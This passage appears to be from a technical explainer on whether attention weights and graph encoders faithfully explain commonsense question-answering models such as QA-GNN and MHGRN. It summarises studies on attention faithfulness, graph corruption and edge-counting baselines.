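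*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced two methods that account for this. Attention rollout multiplies the weights along each path. Attention flow treats the weights as pipe capacities, so the smallest weight on a path limits its flow. Both would favour *beach* here. Both also add weights for residual connections. QA-GNN has residual connections too, so multiplying the attention weights alone understates how much of its own information each node keeps.

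*Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs* (2025) combines the heads in each layer of a graph model, then multiplies the layers' attention matrices to get one overall graph. But a product of weights leaves out the size of the messages. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) notes that rollout also leaves out normalization and the small networks between attention layers. The product is a better guide than the average, but it doesn't measure what the model computed.

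### Counting every route from an edge to the answer

*Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a more careful version of this for graph networks, called GATT. It builds a computation tree with the node whose prediction needs explaining at the top. Below that node are the nodes that send it messages in the last layer, including itself, and below each of those are the nodes that send it messages in the layer before. The same edge can appear in the tree several times.

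GATT's score for an edge *e* is a sum over all these appearances:

$$\phi_e = \sum_{\text{routes from } e \text{ to the target}} \alpha_1\,\alpha_2 \cdots \alpha_m$$

Here $\alpha_1$ is the weight of the edge itself, and the other weights belong to the edges the information then crosses to reach the target.

In one example, a two-layer network makes a prediction about node 27, which has node 40 as a neighbour. Node 40 can affect the prediction through the edge between them in two ways. A message sent in the last layer has a weight of 0.25. A message sent in the first layer has a weight of 0.9, and node 27 then passes it to itself in the last layer with a weight of 0.25. The edge's score is 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475, while averaging its weights in the two layers would give 0.575.

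Averaging is more misleading for edges further from node 27. Node 70 is a neighbour of node 40 but not of node 27. Its message to node 40 in the last layer cannot affect node 27, because no layer remains to pass it on, but the average still includes that message's attention weight.

Shin and colleagues tested GATT on seven datasets, where the task is to classify nodes, for example by assigning a research paper to a field. In each dataset they chose 100 nodes at random and weakened each edge that could affect them, one at a time. They then calculated how well each edge's score correlated with the resulting fall in the model's confidence. A correlation of 1 would mean that the score tracks the fall perfectly, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. These are results for two-layer networks on four of the datasets, using GAT, the standard graph attention network, and a later variant called GATv2:

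| Dataset | GAT, GATT score | GAT, averaged weights | GATv2, GATT score | GATv2, averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.847 | 0.176 | 0.104 | 0.012 |
| Pubmed | 0.881 | 0.165 | 0.063 | 0.013 |
| Arxiv | 0.779 | 0.079 | 0.055 | −0.059 |
| Cornell | 0.809 | 0.339 | 0.266 | 0.021 |

For GAT, the improvement is large. The attention weights contained a lot of information about which edges mattered, and averaging them discarded most of it. With three layers, the gap on Cora was even wider, at 0.864 versus 0.097.

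For GATv2, GATT tracked how much each edge affected the model's confidence better than averaging did, but still poorly. It did much better at the simpler task of picking out edges that changed the predicted class when weakened. On Cora, it ranked such an edge above one that made no difference about 96% of the time, compared with 62% for averaged weights and 50% for guessing.

Shin and colleagues also used artificial graphs in which they knew the right explanation. In one, some nodes carry an infection, and the explanation is the path from an infected node to the target. They scored each method by how often it ranks an edge on the right path above one that isn't. For three-layer models, GATT scored 0.998 on GAT and 0.863 on GATv2. Averaging scored 0.879 and 0.472, so on GATv2 it was slightly worse than guessing.

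An ablation tested which part of GATT was responsible for the correlation by removing the multiplication by later weights and only adding up an edge's weights wherever it appeared. On Pubmed, this lowered the correlation from 0.881 to 0.768 with two layers and from 0.849 to 0.420 with three. The multiplication seems to matter more in deeper networks, so averaging the weights of QA-GNN's five layers may be misleading.

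They conclude that graph attention networks are "indeed highly explainable" if one processes the weights properly. That seems right for GAT on these tasks, but too strong in general given the GATv2 results. The test is also meant to weaken an edge by setting its score to zero before the softmax, but this doesn't remove the edge, and it raises the edge's weight if the score was negative.

GATT would need some adapting for question answering. In QA-GNN the obvious target is the context node, but its final vector is only one of three inputs to the answer score. A message from *crab* to *sea* in the last layer can't affect that vector, but it can affect the answer through the pooled vector of all the concepts. GATT also ignores message size, so it would attribute more influence to *crab* than to *salt water* in the example with 0.08 and 0.40.

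### Very different weights, same answer

Suppose a node receives three messages, the numbers 1, 2 and 3. With attention weights of 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10, the weighted sum is 2. With weights of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45, it is also 2. Judging by the weights, the middle message seems to be the reason for the result in the first case and to hardly matter in the second, but the rest of the network receives the same number in both.

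In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether this happens in real models. They mostly used an LSTM that reads a text in both directions and produces a vector for each word. A single attention layer then computes a weighted sum of the vectors, which the model uses to make its prediction. The tasks included judging film reviews, recognising diagnoses in hospital records and answering questions about short texts.

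They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the input, and how much the output changed when they deleted the word. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Across the datasets, the average agreement between attention and gradients ranged from −0.02 to 0.49, and the figures for deleting words were similar. The two other measures agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention.

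Replacing the LSTM with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately raised attention's agreement with gradients to between 0.50 and 0.79. So the problem was partly that the LSTM mixes information between words. After the LSTM has read the text, the vector for "film" also contains information about the words around it, so a high weight on that vector isn't necessarily a high weight on the word "film".

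In their second experiment, Jain and Wallace kept the trained model and its word vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. One negative film review contained the phrase "what a waste of time". The model put a lot of weight on "waste" and scored the review 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. Jain and Wallace found other weights that emphasised "was" instead and gave the same score. Even shuffling the weights at random typically changed the score by only 0.006.

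They searched for such alternatives across the datasets, making the weights as different as possible while allowing the output to change by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. In many cases they found weights that were almost as different from the originals as their measure allows. The main exception was hospital records that the model classified as showing diabetes, where changing the weights did change the output, probably because a few words in the record are enough to indicate diabetes.

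Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients and deletion aren't a perfect standard of importance, so a disagreement between these measures and attention doesn't prove that attention is wrong. They also note that the trained attention layer might never produce the alternative weights.

### Removing the item with the most weight

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a more direct test. They took trained text classifiers, set the highest attention weight to zero, rescaled the other weights to add up to one and checked whether the predicted class changed. They did the same with a randomly chosen weight. These are their results for a model that first combines words into sentences and then weights the sentences:

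| Dataset | Class changed without the highest-weighted sentence | Class changed without a random sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| IMDB | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| Amazon | 10.3% | 5.4% |
| Yelp | 10.4% | 3.4% |

Removing the highest-weighted sentence was two to five times as likely to change the prediction as removing a random one, so attention isn't arbitrary. But removing the highest-weighted sentence still left the prediction unchanged about 86% to 91% of the time, even though these models usually choose among ten sentences or fewer.

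Serrano and Smith point out that this could partly be redundancy. If several sentences in a question are about sport, any one of them is enough to classify it. Similarly, if *sea* and *ocean* both connect *crab* to *salt water* in a graph, removing *sea* may not change the answer even if the model used it. The test can therefore miss facts that contributed to the answer but weren't necessary for it.

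To deal with this, they removed items one after another until the prediction changed, starting with the item that had the most attention. A good ranking of importance should need few removals. They compared attention with a ranking by gradients, which measured how strongly the output depended on each attention weight. For all 16 models that mixed information between words or sentences, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. For ten of them, it needed fewer in over half of the test cases.

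In some models, Serrano and Smith had to remove a large share of several hundred words before the prediction changed. An explanation showing only the top five words would have missed most of what supported the prediction. In models that didn't mix information between words, removing far fewer words was enough, and attention was about as good a guide as gradients, or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's results for the simple encoder.

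### What the reply rescues

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected mainly to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, without checking whether a single trained model would produce them all. An average IMDB review has 179 words, and the model reduces them to a single score, so we should expect some other set of weights to give the same score.

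They proposed four tests of their own. The simplest was to train the model with all the attention weights fixed to be equal. On two news datasets this slightly lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They concluded that the argument can't be settled on these datasets, because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes records F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention helped there.

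Next, they trained the same model eight times with different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary by chance. The weights stayed quite similar for short film reviews (the SST dataset). They varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes it less impressive that Jain and Wallace could find alternative weights for those records. But this variation is also a problem for anyone who wants to use the weights as an explanation, because the explanation can depend on the random seed.

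In another test, they trained a whole model to imitate the original's predictions while producing different weights. They minimised

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term is the difference between the new model's predictions and the original's, and the second is the difference between their attention weights. A larger λ gives more priority to making the weights different. On IMDB, one such model had an F1 of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original, although their weights differed by 0.405 out of a maximum of 0.693. A single consistent model can therefore make almost the same predictions with very different weights, though this is harder than Jain and Wallace's separate searches suggested.

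In the remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the weights to a much simpler model that processes each word separately, and checked how well it could classify the texts. These are its F1 scores:

| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
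| Weights from the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights from the LSTM trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were more useful than equal ones on every dataset, so ordinary training does put weight on informative words. The alternative weights were usually much worse, so they don't describe the text as well as the original ones.

This is decent evidence that attention weights contain information. It is weaker evidence that they explain the original model's answers, because the test shows that the weights help a different model. The test also provides an example of this problem. On IMDB, the LSTM trained with this setting to have different weights still had an F1 of 0.905, while the simple model using those weights reached only 0.700. A picture of those weights would direct users to fairly uninformative words, even though the LSTM would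 be right just as often.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also accept much of the criticism. They found the comparison with gradients and deletion convincing, and they confirmed that very different weights can exist. But they argue that attention can provide *an* explanation without being the only one. That is enough for someone who wants a plausible explanation, but finding out why the system chose "salt water" requires a faithful one, and for that the reply mostly provides better tests.

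### What carries over to graphs

All three papers studied text models, mostly with a single attention layer on top of an older kind of encoder, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to QA-GNN. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) also notes that the early studies largely used encoder models for classification.

The mixing problem probably carries over, because message passing mixes information between nodes much as an LSTM mixes it between words. By the last layer, the vector for *crab* contains information about *sea*, *salt water* and the question itself, so a high weight on a message from *crab* doesn't mean the model relied on a fact about crabs. The first layer's weights would be easier to connect to particular concepts, but in the round brush question they showed no clear preference.

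In QA-GNN, too, many combinations of attention weights could give the same score, because the model reduces each answer option to a single number while its subgraph can have hundreds of edges, each with a weight in each of five layers. This doesn't mean that ordinary training produces very different combinations, but developers could check by training the encoder several times and comparing the highlighted subgraphs. Another easy test would be to make all the weights equal. If accuracy stayed the same, there would be little reason to show the learned weights.

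More recent research has found similar gaps between attention and influence in transformers. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studies a transformer trained on sequences from number theory. The researchers changed the model's internal values at one position at a time and measured the effect on its output. Position 31 had the largest effect but received less than 0.01 of the attention in the head they examined. Positions 11 and 13 received the most attention across all layers. Position 13 had the second-largest effect, but position 11 wasn't in the top ten. The attention weights were therefore useful for identifying the prime-numbered positions as important, but not for finding which of them mattered most. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), findings like those from 2019 helped persuade researchers to change or switch off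 parts of a model instead of just looking at its attention weights.

For graphs, *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026) still describes the explanatory value of attention as contested. *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (2022) warns that graph attention weights often reflect importance poorly, and that the several weights each edge receives are hard to combine.

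However, weights can track influence in some cases. *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (2026) presents a model for hypergraphs, in which one edge can join more than two nodes. On one dataset, removing the neighbour with the highest weight lowered the predicted probability 12.2 times as much as removing a random neighbour. The ratio was 3.0 when the researchers removed the top ten neighbours, and the effect was weaker on another dataset. They designed this model to be interpretable and to give weight to only a few neighbours, so the results may not hold for a model like QA-GNN, which was not trained for that purpose.

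### Small changes to the graph can change the weights

ConceptNet contains many near-synonyms, and whether a particular one ends up in the subgraph can depend on small details of the question's wording. Suppose *salt water* receives messages from *sea*, with a score of 2.0, and *river*, with a score of 1.0. If the weights on incoming edges add up to one, *sea* gets 0.73 and *river* gets 0.27. Now add *ocean*, with the same score and the same message as *sea*:

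| Neighbour | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| *Sea* | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| *Ocean* | – | 0.42 |
| *River* | 0.27 | 0.16 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the edge from *sea* disappears from the picture. Yet the message that *sea* and *ocean* share now has a total weight of 0.84 instead of 0.73, so it has more influence than before. If it supported the answer, the answer will stay the same while its apparent reason vanishes. (Differences in the number of neighbours cause a related problem when comparing edges at different nodes.)

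Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks*, tried to train graph networks to have more stable weights. They call the result FGAI, for Faithful Graph Attention-based Interpretation. It has to meet four conditions:

- Its highest-weighted neighbours are mostly the same as those of the ordinary attention network.
- Its highest-weighted neighbours stay mostly the same when its weights change slightly.
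- Its predictions are close to those of the ordinary network.
- Its predictions change little when its weights change slightly.

Hu and colleagues measure the first two conditions by the overlap between two top-*k* lists of neighbours. For example, the top-three lists *crab*, *sea*, *river* and *crab*, *sea*, *ocean* have an overlap of two-thirds. The conditions on predictions are necessary because very different weights can produce the same ranking. In their example, the weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.051, 0.049) put the neighbours in the same order but could lead to different predictions. Training minimises a sum of four terms, one for each condition. For the two stability conditions, it searches for the small change that does the most harm.

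The second condition is weaker than it sounds, because it covers changes to the weights but not to the graph. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, moving just over 0.1 from the first neighbour to the second gives the second the highest weight, while with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 it takes just over 0.25. So the condition essentially requires a clear gap between the neighbours on the list and the rest. It doesn't limit how much the weights change when an edge is added. In the example above, adding *ocean* lowered the weight of *sea* by 0.31.

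To test FGAI, Hu and colleagues added edges and neighbouring nodes to a small number of randomly chosen nodes. These are the F1 scores before and after:

| Dataset | GAT before | GAT after | FGAI before | FGAI after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-Photo | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Amazon-CS | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Coauthor-CS | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Coauthor-Physics | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

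FGAI clearly makes GAT's predictions more robust, but it wasn't always the best method. On Amazon-Photo with GATv2, adversarial training, a general defence against perturbed inputs, scored 0.88 both before and after perturbation, while FGAI scored 0.82 and 0.83.

These results are weaker evidence about explanations. GAT's weights changed a lot, but so did its predictions, and a faithful explanation *should* change when the prediction does. The graph transformer is the most relevant comparison because its F1 on Amazon-Photo fell only from 0.85 to 0.81. FGAI reduced the change in its attention weights by 28%, compared with 79% for GAT, so the benefit was much smaller where the predictions had mostly stayed the same. Comparing the weights only at nodes whose predictions didn't change would be more informative.

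Hu and colleagues also removed up to half of the edges, starting with either the highest or the lowest weights. On the original graphs, removing high-weight edges harmed predictions more, as it should if weights reflect influence. After an attack inserted nodes into the graph, removing the lowest-weight edges made ordinary GAT and GATv2 more accurate. Those edges must have been affecting the predictions, although a picture of the weights would have left them out. With FGAI, removing high-weight edges still did more harm than removing low-weight ones.

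That is better evidence of faithfulness than stability, because an explanation that always highlights the same three edges is stable whether or not the model uses them. FGAI's first condition also keeps it close to the ordinary attention weights, so it may reproduce their errors. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) reports that a different kind of training, which concentrates attention on fewer neighbours, made attention explanations more faithful.

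A mathematical guarantee of stability would be better than any of these tests, but is hard to get for attention. *On the Informativeness of Structural Stability Bounds for GNNs* (2026) derives limits on how much a network's output can change when its graph changes. For GIN, a graph network without attention, the limit is useful if the change to the graph is small enough. For GAT with one attention head, the limit is never better than a trivial one that ignores the size of the change. The proof has to assume that a node's attention weights change as much as possible whenever its neighbours change. The real weights may be much more stable, and the researchers suggest looking for a tighter limit based on how much attention the added and removed neighbours receive.

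## Testing whether the answer depends on what the graph says

If a system answers "salt water" because ConceptNet lists the sea as a place where crabs live, it should do worse when that entry is changed to somewhere else. Raman and colleagues (2020) tested this by corrupting the graph that a trained model used. In *GNN Is a Counter?* (2021), Wang, Zhang and colleagues replaced the graph encoder with one that does little more than count edges, and accuracy went up slightly.

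### Corrupting every edge

Raman and colleagues trained MHGRN with the original ConceptNet and then froze its parameters. They corrupted every edge in the graph and ran the model on the test questions again. They used the smaller version of BERT as their language model, so their accuracies are lower than those of the RoBERTa systems. They also tested RN, a simpler model that weights whole paths by attention, and got broadly similar results.

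They corrupted the graph in five ways. These are examples of what could happen to the fact (crab, at location, sea):

- Swapping relations: two random edges exchange their relations, which might produce (crab, causes, sea).
- Replacing relations: the edge gets whichever relation a separate scoring model considers least likely between *crab* and *sea*.
- Rewiring: the edge leads from *crab* to a concept that wasn't its neighbour, such as *stapler*.
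- Deleting: the edge disappears, along with all but ten of the edges in the whole graph.
- Learned policy: a program trained by reinforcement learning chooses a new relation.

The policy picks a concept at random, chooses one of its edges, and gives that edge one of the relations the scoring model scores as least likely. It makes as many changes as the graph has edges. Its reward is higher when the frozen model's answers are closer to the correct ones, so it learns to make implausible changes that harm those answers as little as possible.

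To check that the result really was nonsense, Raman and colleagues used the scoring model to estimate how likely each remaining edge was to belong in ConceptNet. The average was 0.940 for the original graph and 0.314 for the policy's version on CommonsenseQA. Swapping relations left it at 0.831, probably because many edges have the same common relation and a swap often changes nothing. (Deleting edges left it at 0.933, but only because the few surviving edges were genuine.)

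The table gives MHGRN's accuracy on both datasets. It includes two further tests, in which Raman and colleagues replaced the graph encoder's output with zeros or with random numbers.

| What the frozen model received | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original graph | 57.21% | 68.00% |
| Relations chosen by the policy | 55.52% | 67.70% |
| Swapped relations | 53.42% | 67.30% |
| Least likely relations | 52.22% | 67.60% |
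| Rewired edges | 52.22% | 67.00% |
| All but ten edges deleted | 51.00% | 67.60% |
| Zeros instead of the encoder's output | 53.99% | 66.40% |
| Random numbers instead of the encoder's output | 52.48% | 65.90% |
| No graph (a separately trained model) | 53.41% | 62.00% |

### OpenBookQA: a gain without the facts

MHGRN answered 30 more of the 500 OpenBookQA test questions correctly than the model without a graph. Deleting nearly every fact in ConceptNet lowered MHGRN's score by only two questions, so the deleted facts can't have been necessary for most of the gain.

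Deleting the edges doesn't cut off the graph side completely, because the encoder can still use the vectors of the concepts in the text. Replacing the encoder's output with zeros removes all its information about which option is right, because the zeros are the same for every option of every question. MHGRN still kept 22 of its 30 extra answers with the zeros in place.

Most of the gain must therefore have come from the text side of the joint model. Perhaps training alongside a graph encoder made the language model better at these questions. The gain could also be luck, since fine-tuning on OpenBookQA is unstable and RoBERTa's accuracy without a graph varies by more than two points between runs. Either way, most of the improvement a developer would credit to the graph had little to do with the facts users would see.

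### CommonsenseQA: the simple corruptions did harm

On CommonsenseQA, the original graph raised MHGRN's score by 3.80 points, or about 47 questions, and all four simple corruptions removed the whole gain. Replacing the encoder's output with zeros left a gain of only 0.58 points. When Raman and colleagues replaced relations gradually, the gain disappeared once they had changed about 60% of the edges. So MHGRN did use something in the graph on this dataset.

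The difference between the datasets makes sense because Talmor and colleagues built CommonsenseQA from ConceptNet. The graph therefore contains useful information for nearly every question, so the model is more likely to learn to use it during training.

With the policy's graph, MHGRN kept 2.11 of the 3.80 points. Raman and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't use the graph as a person would, which seems right, since a person would get little help from a graph full of false relations. But the choice of relation still affected MHGRN's accuracy, even when every choice was nonsense to a human reader. The policy's graph and the one with the least likely relations were about equally senseless (0.314 and 0.329), yet accuracy was 3.3 points higher with the policy's. MHGRN seems to have used relations as signals for predicting the right option, regardless of their meaning.

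The smaller differences in the CommonsenseQA column call for some caution. The figures are averages over three runs, but several are identical to two decimal places, which would be unlikely if the averages were independent. RN, for example, scored 53.42% with swapped relations, with the least likely relations and with rewired edges, and MHGRN also scored 53.42% with swapped relations.

### What people made of the paths

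Raman and colleagues also checked whether MHGRN's explanations made sense to people. They sampled 30 questions that MHGRN had answered correctly and took its highest-weighted path for each answer option, from both the original graph and the policy's. Three people rated whether each path made sense (readability) and whether it was relevant to the question and option (usability). These are the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1:

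| Graph | CommonsenseQA, readability | CommonsenseQA, usability | OpenBookQA, readability | OpenBookQA, usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.360 | 0.081 | 0.357 | 0.111 |
| Policy's | 0.353 | 0.115 | 0.199 | 0.100 |

One question was about James, who wanted to be more personal and chose not to print his cards. The path from the original graph was "*print* is an antonym of *handwritten*", which the raters found sensible and useful. The path from the policy's graph was "*print* does not desire *handwritten*", which they rated zero for both sense and usefulness. The averages show that paths as good as the antonym one were rare, even with the original graph.

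The study's raters agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.19 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They also rated a path for every answer option, so on CommonsenseQA four-fifths of the paths led to wrong answers. Low ratings for those paths aren't faults in the explanation a user would normally see, so separate ratings for the chosen option would have been more informative.

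Even so, usability of about 0.1 is far below the ratings of 0.80 to 0.98 that people gave LMExplainer's paragraphs. The questions and scales were different, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But you would expect such a gap if much of the sense in a written explanation comes from the language model that writes it.

### What a pruned model can do without

Wang and colleagues instead tested how much of a graph encoder a system needs to reach the same accuracy.

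They used a pruning method called sparse variational dropout. During training, it treats each parameter as a bell curve instead of a fixed number, and an extra term in the training objective favours more noise. If a parameter can vary widely without harming the answers, its noise grows until the method sets it to zero. The share of parameters that survive in a layer therefore shows how much the resulting model depends on that layer.

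Pruning did not lower accuracy. On the in-house CommonsenseQA test, KagNet went from 69.0% to 70.5%, MHGRN from 71.1% to 72.7%, and QA-GNN from 73.4% to 73.6%. The layers differed a lot in how much survived:

- In all three models, almost nothing survived in the layers that process the concepts' starting vectors.
- In QA-GNN, the layer for the relevance scores disappeared completely.
- QA-GNN's query and key layers, which produce the attention weights, kept only a small share of their parameters. The layer that produces the messages kept somewhat more.
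- The part that encodes each edge's relation and node types kept a large share.

The result for the query and key layers matters for explanations based on attention weights. If those layers ignored their inputs entirely, every edge would get the same score, and the softmax would give equal weights to all the edges it normalizes together. In a picture that shows these weights as line thickness, the thickness would then depend only on how many edges each node had. The layers in the pruned QA-GNN didn't ignore their inputs entirely, but they came close enough to suggest that the task can be done with little use of attention.

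The missing concept vectors are just as much of a problem for a highlighted subgraph. Without them, a graph encoder can't distinguish *sea* from *beach* if both are connected in the same way. A node's label might convince a user even though the encoder doesn't use it.

### An encoder that counts

Wang and colleagues then built the Graph Soft Counter, which keeps little more than the edge encoding. A small network gives each edge a number between 0 and 1, called a soft count, based on the edge's relation and the types of the two nodes it connects. The encoder doesn't use concept vectors, relevance scores or attention. It has about 3,000 parameters, compared with about 2.8 million in QA-GNN's graph part.

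After that, the Soft Counter only adds numbers. It runs two rounds of message passing in which every node holds a single number, and the context node's final number becomes the graph score. The system adds this score to a text score from RoBERTa to get the option's total.

Take the question "Where do adults use glue sticks?" with the options *office* and *classroom*, and suppose the soft counts are as follows:

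- Each edge between the context node and a concept counts 0.1.
- The edge that places glue sticks in the office or the classroom counts 0.2.
- A *RelatedTo* edge between *adult* and *office* counts 0.3, and *classroom* has no such edge.

For simplicity, each edge has the same count in both directions. In the first round, every concept adds up the counts on its own edges. In the second, the context node takes each concept's total, plus the count on the edge that connects them, and adds everything up:

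| Concept | *Office*: concept's total | *Office*: passed to context node | *Classroom*: concept's total | *Classroom*: passed to context node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Glue stick* | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| *Adult* | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| The option | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Graph score | | 1.6 | | 1.0 |

If the text scores are 2.0 for *office* and 2.3 for *classroom*, the totals are 3.6 and 3.3. The text alone would have led to *classroom*, so the graph changed the answer. We can trace the change to the extra edge, which added 0.3 at each end. This explanation is faithful, but it amounts to "*office* has one more edge". The score would be the same if the extra edge joined *office* to *glue stick* instead of *adult*.

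An extra edge between *adult* and *glue stick* with a soft count of 0.9 would add 1.8 to the graph score of both options, so it couldn't affect which one wins. Wang and colleagues list the 30 kinds of edge with the highest soft counts in the real model. Of these, 20, including the top nine, connect two question concepts. Those edges are normally the same for every option and cancel out. The highest count for an edge between a question concept and an option concept is only 0.31. Wang and colleagues describe a higher count as a sign of importance, but ranking edges by soft count would mostly highlight edges that made no difference to the choice.

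### How well counting works

Wang and colleagues also tested an even plainer counter. It counts how often each combination of node type, relation and node type occurs in the subgraph, then gives the counts to a small two-layer network. There is no message passing at all. These are the results on the in-house CommonsenseQA test, all with RoBERTa:

| Graph part | Accuracy | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
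| None | 68.69% | 0.56 |
| QA-GNN | 73.41% | 0.92 |
| Plain edge counts, one hop | 73.62% | 0.12 |
| Plain edge counts, two hops | 74.13% | 0.08 |
| Graph Soft Counter | 74.48% | 0.41 |

The Soft Counter's lead over QA-GNN is about 13 questions out of 1,241, and on the official test the two systems scored almost the same, at 76.2% and 76.1%. It is safer to conclude that counting is as good as QA-GNN than that it is better. Even that is striking, because the Soft Counter's graph component uses only the number of edges of each kind.

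On OpenBookQA, the Soft Counter scored 70.3% with RoBERTa and 86.7% with AristoRoBERTa, compared with 67.8% and 82.8% for QA-GNN. Yasunaga and colleagues had originally reported 70.5% for QA-GNN with RoBERTa. Wang and colleagues found that this figure came from choosing the version of each model with the highest test score. They recalculated it by choosing the version with the development questions instead.

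The Soft Counter was also most accurate when it used only the concepts in the question and answer option. When Wang and colleagues added other concepts, with limits from 32 to 256 nodes, accuracy was between 72.8% and 74.4%. In the crab example, the most accurate version would leave out *sea*, the concept that makes the explanation convincing.

Counting may help partly because of how CommonsenseQA was built. ConceptNet links four of the five options to the source concept by the same relation, and a crowd worker made up the fifth. A counter can give a lower score to an option that lacks the usual edge, without any information about what the words mean. Ruling out one option in five raises the accuracy of guessing from 20% to 25%.

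MHGRN's result on this dataset is also consistent with counting. Swapping relations across all of ConceptNet changes how many edges of each kind a subgraph contains, so it would also disrupt a model that counts them.

### Not needed is different from not used

Wang and colleagues trained the models with a penalty on the number of parameters kept, rather than pruning a finished model. Suppose a model could recognise right answers either from edge counts or from its attention weights. Ordinary training might lead it to use attention, while the penalty would push it towards the counts, which need fewer parameters. Both models could be equally accurate, but you would learn little from the pruned one about how the ordinary one worked. The pruning results show that these questions can be answered with little use of attention weights, but the original QA-GNN may still have relied on them.

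Accuracy on the development questions fell by only about a point when Yasunaga and colleagues removed relation types from QA-GNN, but the whole benefit of the graph disappeared when Raman and colleagues swapped the relations under a frozen MHGRN. This isn't a clean comparison because the models are different, but a trained model can easily depend on something it could have learned to do without.

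Wang and colleagues offer some evidence that the original models are also counting. The Soft Counter's correct answers overlap more with those of QA-GNN and MHGRN than with those of RoBERTa alone. This is fairly weak support, because more accurate models will share more correct answers anyway. Chance also affects the overlap, since two runs of the Soft Counter, whose average accuracy is about 74%, were both right on only 69% of the questions.

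### Later tests on other systems

Raman and colleagues had already found a similar pattern in recommender systems that use a graph of facts about films or songs to suggest new ones. On a film dataset, the RippleNet system scored 97.46 both with the original graph and after they swapped every relation, and 91.30 without a graph. Deleting the edges lowered the score to 90.22, so the score depended on the edges but not on their relation labels.

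In *KG4RecEval*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested more recommender systems on four datasets. They removed the graph's knowledge, deleted part of it, or replaced the concepts and relations in randomly chosen facts. None of these changes necessarily lowered accuracy, even for users with little history, and an altered graph sometimes gave the best result. Whether the graph helped depended heavily on the dataset and the system.

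The results are quite different for generative models that read the retrieved facts as text. In *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?*, Sui, He and colleagues (2024) applied Raman and colleagues' four simple corruptions to a graph for open-ended questions, such as why Nixon chose to resign. They measured the share of statements in each answer that an outside source supported. With the original graph, GPT-4o's share rose from 55% to 73% when it received separate triples, and to 76% when it received paths.

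Corrupting the graph lowered these scores. Once about half of the edges were wrong, answers based on triples or paths were worse than those from a model that reasoned step by step without a graph. Answers based on connected subgraphs were less affected. *Making Theft Useless* (2026) describes planting false facts in a graph so that a thief can't use it. It found that the false facts strongly influenced the answers of four language models, although a model sometimes rejected one because of what it already knew, for example that a film has only one release date.

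Petkar, K and colleagues (2025) ran a modern counterpart of the edge-counting test on systems that pass a graph encoder's output to a large language model. In *A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening?*, they replaced the encoder with a few trainable vectors that contain no information about the graph. On questions about invented subway networks, such as the shortest route using only air-conditioned lines, the modified systems did about as well as the originals. The prompts also described the network in words, so the answers may still have depended on the facts about it even though the encoder was redundant. *When Structure Doesn't Help* (2025) similarly found that a specialised graph encoder for molecules was no better than a small text model.

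But graph encoders aren't always redundant. One system that Petkar and colleagues tested scored 86.7% with its encoder when sorting research papers in the Cora dataset by topic, while the same language model scored 28.7% without one.

### Running both tests

A developer can run both tests on an existing joint model. The corruption test doesn't involve retraining that model:

1. Train a text-only version with the same language model, the same tuning and several random seeds, to measure how much the graph adds.
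2. Freeze the joint model, set the graph encoder's output to zero, and run the test questions again.
3. Restore the encoder's output, corrupt the edges in each retrieved subgraph while leaving the nodes alone, and run the questions once more.

Step 2 is less clean for QA-GNN than for MHGRN. The context node's final vector includes a copy of the text embedding, so setting it to zero removes some text as well. (Text-detached models, covered in the next section, do the reverse and remove the text on purpose.)

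The result of step 3 depends on how the graph is corrupted. Deleting edges gives the model graphs unlike any in its training data, and that mismatch alone can lower accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, MHGRN was less accurate with its edges deleted (51.00%) than with its whole graph output set to zero (53.99%).

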